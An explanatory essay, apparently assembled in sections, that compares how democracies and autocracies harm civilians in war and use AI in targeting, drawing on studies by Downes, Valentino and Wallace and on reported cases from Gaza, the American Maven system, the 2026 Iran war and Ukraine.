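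Some of the people building Chinese AI already feel they are in a race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu says that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would carry on, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone cheaply. Amodei's reasoning on the American side is similar. But Liu breaks off when he starts to describe a communist future, because he worries that the censors won't let the post through. No American critic of Amodei has to worry about that, and Current Affairs, an American magazine, could attack him for arming a military run by "an unhinged imperialist billionaire".

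### Whom the checks protect

On the conditional view, a check works only if the people harmed can do something about it. Migrants can sometimes sue but usually can't vote in national elections. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's critics object to its partnership with Palantir, a software company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Foreigners harmed by an air strike depend on journalists to report it and on voters in the attacking country to care.

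Anthropic's limits in its dispute with the Pentagon follow a similar line. The *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* warns about surveillance because the government could combine records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable, but he allows that they may prove critical to national defence. That objection would not apply to a reliable weapon, whatever its effect on the people it was aimed at.

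Defenders answer that democratic checks do eventually extend to the treatment of foreigners. American journalists exposed the torture of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2004, and courts-martial followed. The press in an autocracy would probably have achieved less. But the courts-martial convicted mostly low-ranking soldiers, and the exposure depended on photographs, which are easier to publish than a faulty target list on a classified server.

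Democratic accountability is weaker still for exports. When a company in a democracy sells surveillance equipment abroad, its workers and shareholders at home benefit, but the people being watched usually cannot vote in that democracy. The government can block the sale, but it has the strongest reason to do so when the sale threatens its own security. The main American limits on selling advanced chips to China are based on security, and Washington has loosened them for commercial reasons. Rendall and colleagues cite its decision to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. Human rights concerns sometimes lead to limits too, as in 2019, when the United States restricted sales of American technology to Chinese surveillance companies over abuses in Xinjiang.

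Carrozza and colleagues find interest in Chinese-style surveillance technology in Myanmar's military government as well as in Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They think this interest comes from governing elites wanting more control over the population. The effect of a purchase then depends on whether anyone in the buying country can stop those elites. One study found that Huawei's sales increased digital repression in autocracies but found no such effect in democracies.

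Amodei thinks the maker matters more than this. He wrote in November that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and "the societies that govern it", because developers decide what safeguards a model has. This is a good reply for AI that runs on the developer's own computers. Hendrix read out a Wall Street Journal headline, "Anthropic says Iran used its American AI model to target US Navy warships". It shows that a democratic maker can't guarantee how foreigners use its product, but can detect and disclose misuse. The maker can also close the account. A company that has sold a camera network can't easily switch it off, and a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't take it back. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies often publish models this way, and that users can then remove the safeguards. The conditional view is therefore weakest for hosted models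 and strongest for equipment.

Critics outside the United States and China tend to see both as foreign powers. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Even if American voters made their own government perfectly responsible, Kenyans could still have no influence over the models they use. Amodei's proposed coalition would let more countries join and share the benefits, but its founding members would set the terms.

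A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, treats every power's account of AI risk as strategic. In its analysis, Americans emphasise extinction, which makes Silicon Valley essential to any solution, Europeans emphasise ethics, which suits their skill at regulation, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, argues that talk of a race hides how much of China's approach to AI comes from its own history and the Communist Party's need for control. But he also finds little in Chinese society that could counterbalance the state, which is much of what defenders of the democratic case argue.

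### What each side expects to find

The disagreement comes down to six subjects on which there is at least some evidence:

| | Defenders of the democratic case | Structural view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct in war | Democracies harm fewer civilians than autocracies in similar wars | Harm depends on how long and desperate the war is, for every regime | Democracies protect their own soldiers and citizens, and foreign civilians much less |
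| Military AI | Democracies adopt limits earlier and keep them when they are costly | Rivals adopt similar systems and loosen their limits together | Limits are firmer on weapons that could endanger a country's own side |
| Exports | Democracies more often refuse repressive buyers | Sellers everywhere follow profit and alliances | Sellers differ little, and the harm depends on the buyer's institutions |
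| Policing | Democracies have more limits and fewer abuses | Use follows wealth and security budgets | Limits protect citizens well, and migrants and unpopular minorities less |
| Developer safety | Companies in democracies test and disclose more | Testing shrinks everywhere as rivals catch up | Companies guard best against harms that people at home would notice |
| Checks under pressure | Checks may bend, but they recover | Checks give way once the threat seems large enough | Checks hold where someone affected can sue, and fail in secret or abroad |

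Defenders and conditional critics differ least on policing, since both expect democracies to treat their own citizens better. They differ more clearly on war and exports, where the people at risk are mostly foreigners. To test the structural view, researchers need to compare countries with similar wealth and similar enemies but different regimes, and to follow the same country as the threat to it grows. The conditional view is the hardest to refute, because its supporters can explain a democracy's good behavior abroad afterwards by saying that its voters happened to be watching. A fair test therefore has to settle beforehand which people count as protected.

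## Whether democracies harm fewer civilians in war

If democracies are more restrained than autocracies, the difference should appear in how they fight. War is also a fairer test than policing at home, because democracy indices don't measure how countries treat foreigners. Political scientists have compiled records of wars between states since the early nineteenth century and compared the harm that each kind of government did. The type of war predicts the killing of civilians better than the type of government does. Democracies treat prisoners of war better than autocracies do, and they comply better with treaties they have ratified.

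### Desperation and conquest

Much of this work is by the American political scientist Alexander Downes. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to find out when governments resort to civilian victimization, a military strategy that targets civilians on purpose, or that uses force without distinguishing them from fighters and so kills large numbers of them. *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) counts as victimization the bombing of cities, blockades that cut off food, massacres, and forced movements of people that lead to many deaths. A massacre by frustrated soldiers counts only if their leaders learn of such killings and let them continue.

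Downes found two main causes, one of which is desperation. In a war of attrition, armies wear each other down for months or years without a breakthrough, and losses exceed what leaders expected. Bombing or starving the enemy's civilians lets a government keep fighting while losing fewer of its own soldiers, and it might push the enemy to give up. Downes regards this as a calculated risk, although it often fails.

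The other cause is conquest. A government that wants to annex territory may see the people living there as a danger, since they could help the enemy's army now and rebel later. It therefore kills them or drives them out. This can begin as soon as its troops arrive, whereas desperation takes time to build.

Neither cause depends on the form of government, but there are two common arguments that democracies should still behave better. The norms argument is that people used to individual rights and limits on power at home apply the same standards to enemies. The institutional argument is that leaders who can lose an election avoid long and costly wars, so they seldom become desperate.

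Accountability could also make democracies more brutal. Democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose power after losing a war, so once a war goes badly they have a strong reason to do whatever might win it. Autocrats have reasons too. Research by Hein Goemans suggests that leaders of partly repressive regimes are the most likely to face exile or execution after a defeat.

### The studies that find no restraint

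In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) tested these arguments using data on civilians killed by states in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. Democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and the difference was statistically significant. Democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more.

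Downes sees this as qualified support for the idea that accountability drives democracies to do whatever it takes to win. He found little support for the norms account, and none for the idea that democracies kill few civilians because they pick easy wars. The latter finding matters for reading the other studies because, if democracies avoided wars of attrition, a study that controlled for the type of war would understate their restraint.

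*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) covered the same years but counted only intentional civilian deaths. It found that regime type didn't explain the killing, and neither did ethnic or religious differences between the two sides. It also found no evidence that countries that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, killed fewer civilians than countries that hadn't. This was also true of democracies that had joined, and of wars in which both sides had. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they had expansive war aims.

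Downes found that democracies were more likely to kill civilians on a very large scale, while Valentino and colleagues found no difference between democracies and other states. Neither result supports the claim that democracies harm fewer civilians in war. But Downes and Valentino's team agree closely on what drives the killing, even though they built their datasets separately.

### Where democracies do better

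The best evidence for democratic restraint concerns captured soldiers. Wallace (2012), in *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, studied 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003, counting the separate fronts of the largest wars as separate wars. He rated each captor's abuse of enemy prisoners as low, medium or high, based on execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced conscription, hard labour, and poor food and housing. The worst of the six set the overall rating, so a captor that fed its prisoners well but executed many of them was still rated high for abuse.

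Wallace estimates that democracies were less than half as likely as other states to commit the highest level of abuse against prisoners, after accounting for the type of war, the enemy's own conduct, treaties and military power. The type of war still mattered more. Attrition roughly doubled the chance of high abuse, and plans to annex territory tripled it. There were also many exceptions, as about a quarter of the democracies treated prisoners fairly brutally and just under a quarter of the autocracies treated them fairly well.

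Wallace told Rutgers Today that respect for rights explains only a little of why democracies that bomb cities still look after prisoners. In his account, democratic leaders are more afraid of what the enemy will do to their own captured soldiers because they answer to the public. His data fit this explanation. When both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely to commit high levels of abuse. When only one side did, he could not distinguish the effect of democracy from zero. But separating the two situations did not make his model fit the data significantly better, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

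The enemy in these wars could retaliate, which bombed civilians usually cannot do. Wallace adds that the usual restraints on democracies have been weaker in irregular wars, citing American abuse of detainees after 2001. This is close to what the conditional view predicts, since democracies protect foreigners mainly when harming them puts their own soldiers at risk.

Treaties are the other area where democracies do better. Morrow (2007, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*) found that democracies that ratify a treaty on the conduct of war are more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. Morrow thinks a democracy's ratification signals that it means to keep the treaty.

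In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a set of draft book chapters, Morrow (2009) examined 947 cases, each covering one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as prisoners, chemical weapons or civilians. He found full compliance with the laws of war in 41% of cases and high compliance, with only minor or infrequent violations, in 32%. Another 21% had frequent major violations, and in the remaining 6% the state more or less ignored the rules.

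Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of any group, including non-democracies. This is partly because democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns of the twentieth century, and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. When Morrow left bombing out, these democracies' excess violations fell by about a third. A democracy's restraint therefore seems to depend heavily on whether it has accepted a rule. New weapons usually arrive before any treaty covers them, as the bomber did.

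The issue a rule covered mattered more than regime type. States complied best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians, a gap of about one step on Morrow's four-step scale. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can't use poison gas unless a commander issues it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. When both sides had ratified the treaty, the enemy's own conduct mattered about as much as the issue did. Democracies that had ratified also showed restraint, but this effect was smaller than the other two.

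The last of these studies covers civil wars as well as wars between states. In *Draining the Sea*, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) examined 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 to see which led to mass killing, defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 civilians within five years. They found that governments often used mass killing as a deliberate strategy against guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local people for supplies, so a government may attack those people instead. Wallace counts this study among those in which democracy acts as a restraint.

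### Why the results differ

Downes's 2007 article and *Draining the Sea* both use a threshold of 50,000 deaths, but their results point in opposite directions, partly because the victims differ. In wars between states, nearly all the victims are foreigners. In civil wars, a government fights among its own citizens, whom democracies rarely kill on a large scale. Democracies mostly fight guerrillas abroad, as occupiers, while most autocracies fight them at home. A study that covers both kinds of war therefore compares regimes in different situations.

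The researchers also disagree about which deaths to count. Downes includes deaths from indiscriminate attacks on military targets if they number in the tens of thousands. Benjamin Valentino classifies deaths by target, so he treats civilian deaths in a strike on a military target as unintended, however many there are. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who studies violence in civil wars, counts only deliberate killings and leaves out famine and disease, so his definition would exclude deaths from a starvation blockade.

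Large numbers of women and children died in the British camps for Boer families during the South African War of 1899 to 1902. Valentino calls these deaths intentional because the policy was aimed at civilians and the deaths were foreseeable. Downes thinks British officials were indifferent and had no wish to kill anyone, but he still includes such cases because his definition does not require an intention to kill.

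A few enormous cases can also decide the result. Take an invented set of six wars, three fought by democracies and three by autocracies:

| | Civilians killed in each war | Wars above 50,000 | Average | Average on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 100; 100; 300,000 | 1 of 3 | About 100,000 | About 1,400 |
| Autocracies | 20,000; 20,000; 20,000 | 0 of 3 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

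On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase counts equally, so a single huge toll has much less influence. Here the democracies look worse on the threshold and the ordinary average, but better on the logarithmic average. Without the war that had 300,000 deaths, the two groups would tie on the threshold, and the democracies would look better on both averages. Valentino and colleagues used logarithms in their main analysis, while Downes's 2007 finding concerns a threshold, which may explain part of their disagreement.

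The largest civilian death tolls inflicted by democracies come mainly from the two world wars. Downes attributes 300,000 deaths to British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. These wars weigh even more when researchers split them into several fronts and treat each as a case. Valentino and colleagues did this, but their finding that regime type makes no difference held when they repeated the analysis without the world wars. It is unclear whether Downes's finding about democracies would survive the same test, because a threshold of 50,000 leaves few cases to begin with.

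Killing 50,000 foreign civilians in a war usually takes bombers, a strong navy or a large army in the field, and many of the richest and strongest states of the twentieth century were democracies. In his 2006 article, Downes left out states he judged unable to kill civilians. Valentino and colleagues kept every state and controlled for relative military strength, because they thought judging who was able to kill civilians was too subjective. Both methods are reasonable, but neither fully separates the effect of democracy from that of military power.

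### Two explanations of the blockade of Germany

Downes's main case study of desperation is Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths from hunger and disease. Polity classifies Britain in 1914 as a democracy, although no women and only about 60% of men could vote in parliamentary elections.

On the norms account, British voters and ministers should have found it wrong to starve children, and should have let food through or stopped the blockade once the harm became clear. There was some basis for expecting this before the war. In 1909 Britain signed the Declaration of London, which would have let most food for civilians pass. The elected House of Commons approved a bill to implement it, but the unelected House of Lords rejected the bill in 1911. In March 1915 Britain announced it would stop all goods going to or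 from Germany, and it kept the blockade going for months after the armistice of November 1918.

Norms did affect how British leaders talked about the blockade. Downes points out that their memoirs never mention the aim of starving the German people. President Truman similarly described Hiroshima and Nagasaki as purely military targets. If these leaders had believed their publics were indifferent, they would have had less reason to hide such things. But hiding a policy doesn't protect its victims, and it prevents voters from judging the policy.

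The desperation account fits the sequence of events better. By early 1915 the armies on the western front were stuck in trenches, and thousands of men died in attacks that gained little ground. The blockade let Britain use its strongest service, the navy, to hurt Germany without losing more soldiers. But Britain began to restrict food shipments in the autumn of 1914, before the war had dragged on for long, which weakens the account. Britain also justified the March 1915 measures as retaliation for Germany's submarine campaign against shipping. Both governments were trying to cut off each other's supplies, as a structuralist would expect.

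In *Victims of War* (2008), a review of Downes's book, the historian Hew Strachan argues that this explanation is too simple. He argues that Germany's own leaders caused part of the hunger by taking workers off the farms and distributing food badly. He also thinks that Downes blames malnutrition for too many of the deaths, especially those from tuberculosis, and that the German high command sought an armistice because of the military situation, not the blockade.

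Strachan's more important objection is that regime type mattered more in the world wars than Downes allows. British propaganda distinguished the German people from the Kaiser, and the blockade's planners hoped that hungry Germans would overthrow him. The Allies believed this had happened in 1918 and hoped bombing would lead Germans to overthrow Hitler too. On this view, democracies attacked civilians partly because they believed ordinary people could bring down a tyrant. Democracies also fought on for years because they thought they were defending fundamental values, and that belief helped them justify breaking the rule against harming civilians.

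If Strachan is right, regime type did predict conduct, but in the opposite direction from what defenders of democracy expect, and conduct depended partly on the enemy's regime. His explanation is hard to test statistically because democracies almost never fight one another. Nearly all their enemies are autocracies, so there are few wars to compare with the ones he describes.

Strachan finds Downes more convincing on the American bombing of Japan in 1944 and 1945. American commanders wanted to force a surrender by burning Japanese cities, and so avoid an invasion that would have killed many Americans. One of many such raids, on Fukuoka in June 1945, destroyed 22% of the city's buildings. The hope of a popular revolution explains less in Japan's case than in Germany's, because the Kaiser's Germany had some elected institutions and Japan had much less for the Allies to appeal to.

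### Whether democracies changed after about 1970

Strachan summarises Downes as saying that democracies were as likely as other regimes to target civilians "at least until 1970". Defenders could accept the evidence so far and reply that it describes an earlier kind of democracy. Since then, television has brought foreign wars into people's homes, human rights groups have grown, and the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions have set rules on attacks that endanger civilians.

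The American-led war against Iraq in 1991 is good evidence that democracies have become more sensitive to civilian deaths. American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command centre. Iraqi officials were using it to shelter their families, and the strike killed 200 to 300 civilians, a toll that would have drawn little attention in 1945. American officials then put Baghdad off limits, and few strikes hit the city for the rest of the war.

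Downes has a different explanation. He agrees that the United States did not aim at civilians in the 1991 Gulf War or the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but notes that it won both quickly against much weaker opponents. It never became desperate, so its norms were never tested by the fear of losing. He is unsure whether this restraint would last against a stronger enemy. If norms explain the restraint, it should last, but the evidence can't settle the question because no democracy since 1970 has fought a long war of attrition against an equal that threatened its survival.

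The totals have also improved less than the change in targeting would suggest. Downes's 2007 article found that democracies did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars. In *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used Downes's data on 100 interstate wars and treated civilian deaths as unintentional if the state responsible had not targeted civilians. Such deaths rose from 17% of civilian deaths between 1823 and 1900 to 59% after 1990, and from about 84 a year to 1,688.

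Carpenter calls this a rough first cut. It doesn't separate democracies from autocracies, and there were few interstate wars after 1990, so one or two of them could account for much of the change. It does suggest how a government could follow the laws of war carefully and still kill a great many civilians. Those laws ban attacks aimed at civilians but set much less clear limits on how many may die by accident.

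In Wallace's data, wars after 1949 were 44% more likely than earlier ones to involve the highest level of prisoner abuse. The gap between democracies and other states may have widened in those years, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

Most of these datasets end in 2003, and *Draining the Sea* stops in 2000, so they leave out the occupation of Iraq, most American drone strikes, the war in Ukraine, and the wars in Gaza and elsewhere in which AI helped select targets. Ukraine could be especially informative because it is a long war of attrition between states. Russian forces have caused most of the civilian deaths that United Nations monitors have recorded there. That fits the claim that democracies harm fewer civilians, but it also fits the claim that wars of conquest lead to more civilian harm, since Russia is trying to annex Ukrainian territory.

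Ukraine also relies on democracies for many of its weapons, so it has reason to care what they think. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014), a study of democratic third parties in interstate wars, argues that states are more likely to spare civilians when they expect pressure from other countries. If so, a warring country's restraint may depend partly on the regimes of its suppliers and allies, which a study that records only the country's own regime type would miss.

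### How much democratic publics mind

Elections can protect foreign civilians only if voters object to killing them. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, surveyed Americans to test whether they do. The survey described an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and two million in another. A clear majority approved of the strike even when it would kill two million.

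Respondents faced roughly the choice that the desperation account describes, and most chose to save their own soldiers. This suggests that public pressure in a long war could push a democratic government towards killing civilians. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked people in Britain, France and Israel similar questions and found substantial support for such strikes there too.

Other researchers think the survey's design encouraged these answers. Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of the experiment with a conventional bombing. They found that most Americans believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing fell when the questions prompted people to think about law and ethics first. In a real war, voters would hear legal and ethical arguments, but they would also hear the government's arguments and be much more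 frightened than people filling in a questionnaire.

Voters may also care more about the rules when the enemy keeps them. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a separate survey experiment by Chilton, found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply with the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same. This matches Wallace's explanation of why democracies treat prisoners well. Such reciprocity would give less protection to civilians whose country cannot strike back.

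## How democracies and autocracies use AI in war

Most statistical studies of war use data that end in 2003, and the earliest documented uses of AI in targeting date from 2017. Evidence on AI targeting therefore comes from only a few cases, though some are very detailed. The two best-documented users are Israel and the United States, both of which V-Dem rates as electoral democracies.

### Israel in Gaza

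Before the war in Gaza, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year there and that a computer program now found 100 in a day. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army used several such programs. One, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) reported that another, Lavender, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when people on the list came home.

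Most of this comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. According to the magazine's investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army often chose unguided bombs to strike the homes after Lavender and the tracking program had run. It also raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill in a strike, and its software for estimating how many people were in a house was inaccurate.

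The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), a human review of a name could take as little as 20 seconds. At these rates, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed, and one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. But the error rate comes from the army's own check of a sample, and a looser definition of a militant would have made the same list look more accurate.

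According to Fortune (2024), the Israeli army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative and authorized more than 100 for one senior commander. These were upper limits, so they don't show how many people a typical strike killed. The war killed almost 15,000 Palestinians in its first six weeks, more than half of them women and children.

The army disputes much of this account. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, Fortune reports. It also said it does not strike when it expects excessive civilian harm. In a later statement carried by the NZ Herald, it said its AI tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation.

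The Opinio Juris legal analysis *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts partly agree. A program that combines intelligence about people can be a useful starting point if analysts then investigate each name. The important disagreement is about what happened next. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds would meet the army's requirement that an officer sign off, but would hardly be checking anything.

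RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that technology can limit or increase civilian deaths, depending on the stage of targeting at which an army uses it. The death toll also depends on what commanders permit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 100 targets and accepts up to 5 civilian deaths for each, or 500 in total. If software finds 1,000 targets, the permitted total rises to 5,000 under the same rules. If commanders then accept 15 deaths per target, it rises to 15,000. The officers described both changes in Gaza, and nobody outside the army has the data to separate their effects.

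The case fits the conditional view of democratic restraint better than the defenders' view. Like Palestinians in the West Bank, people in Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections, and the army loosened its limits just after the deadliest attack in Israel's history. But an Israeli magazine exposed the practice, and its sources said the army stopped bombing junior operatives in their homes in this way, partly because of American pressure. They also gave less flattering reasons, including that the bombing had already destroyed many of the homes.

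### Maven and the American war in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train software to recognise people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google left the project after the 2018 protests, and Palantir then took a leading role. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports on one screen. It proposes targets, and American officers decide whether to strike.

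*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven seems to have made no error, since there was a vehicle, but the Americans had to decide whether the people in it were dangerous.

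Shabibi also finds that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, with no evidence that the software reduced it. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year, which could explain the increase. The Pentagon keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret, so researchers can't compare strikes that used the software with those that didn't.

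The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military said it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to search large amounts of data in seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. It is less clear how much AI contributed, because American planners had been studying Iran for decades. The Washington Post reported in March that Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven, even though the company was refusing some of the Pentagon's terms.

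On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The article also reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

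*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to Trump, summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Their account does not settle who was at fault. A human analyst working from the same old images could have made the same mistake, but might also have had time to look for newer ones.

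Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, so mistakes will happen. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, blames old habits more than machines. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody questions. He thinks AI can speed up that kind of error, and that checking the results afterwards matters most. He also says armies rarely ask for software features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

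Trump blamed Iran for the strike before the investigation was close to finished, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence in response to the attack. This partly supports the claim that democracies correct themselves after someone exposes a failure. However, the military made these changes without officially acknowledging responsibility, and outsiders can't check whether the new procedures work.

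### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia mostly use AI to guide small drones. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers have added software that keeps the drone on its target for the last part of the flight. The pilot has usually already chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate relies on people in Ukraine's drone programme, who know the subject best but have reason to promote it.

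A fully autonomous drone would search for targets and choose one itself. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could do this, and published photographs of its components, including an American-designed Nvidia computer module. The parts show that the drone can run image-recognition software, but not that Russia lets it attack without a pilot's approval. Ukraine also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless.

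Ukraine also wants autonomy for its drones, and is short of soldiers. But it isn't a clear test of what democracies do, because it can't hold national elections under martial law and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy in recent years. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the danger in Minab was a familiar one in semi-autonomous warfare.

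The worst documented drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine involved very little autonomy. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity in Kherson, where pilots with full control of their drones watched civilians through cameras, hunted them in the streets and killed them. Rules requiring human control would not have protected these victims, because such rules assume that the human wants to obey the law.

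China has no comparable record because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese military writers describe a future of "intelligentized" warfare, and Georgetown University researchers found 343 AI-related contracts in the army's purchasing records for 2020, covering uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. These records show what the army wants but little about how its officers would use AI in a war. The lack of AI-assisted killing by China is not evidence of restraint, because China has not had the opportunity.

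### The rules each government sets itself

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but most new ones need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

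The 2023 version of the directive was still in force when the Iran war began, since OpenAI cited it in contract terms published at the end of February 2026. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive also covers little of what happened in Gaza or Iran, because Lavender and Maven recommend targets for people to approve and so aren't autonomous weapons under this definition. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave them out too.

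The Pentagon's rules on civilian harm have changed much more. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, The New York Times showed that the victims were not the militants the military had described. The Biden administration adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The press, the government and the legislature responded much as defenders of democracy would hope. But in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to close the civilian-protection offices, and most of their staff left. He also dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force. Erfan counts the "gutted" civilian-protection office among the causes of the Minab strike.

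An American reform adopted under pressure from the press lasted about three years before a new administration undid most of it without repealing the law. In January 2026, a month before the attack on Iran, Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces.

China's official position sounds stricter than the American one. Since 2018 China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But a Chinese working paper from that year defined such weapons so narrowly that an army could accept the ban and still field nearly every autonomous weapon it could build. Under that definition, for example, a weapon must work without human intervention throughout its mission and be impossible to stop once it has started.

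Russia says existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and opposes a new treaty. It also wants to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. When Russia voted against a United Nations resolution in 2023, it said the text would undermine what members had built under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

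All three governments therefore remain free to build autonomous weapons. The American directive is the most detailed of the published rules, and the public can notice if the Pentagon breaks it. That is a real difference between the regimes, but it has done little for people targeted with software that the directive doesn't cover.

### Votes and pledges

Since 2023 the United Nations General Assembly has voted every year on a nonbinding resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. Governments have also endorsed documents at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Computer Weekly lists the 2023 opponents, Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the 2024 result, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the 2025 vote. The table uses V-Dem's classification, which counts India as an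 autocracy.

| Vote or document | In favour | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN committee vote, November 2023 | 164 | None against; Israel abstained | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against; China, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the UAE abstained |
| UN committee vote, November 2024 | 161 | None against | Belarus, North Korea and Russia against |
| UN General Assembly vote, December 2025 | 164 | United States among the six against | Russia among the six against |
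| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Over 50 | United States endorsed | China endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Over 60 | United States endorsed | China did not |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | United States did not endorse | China did not |

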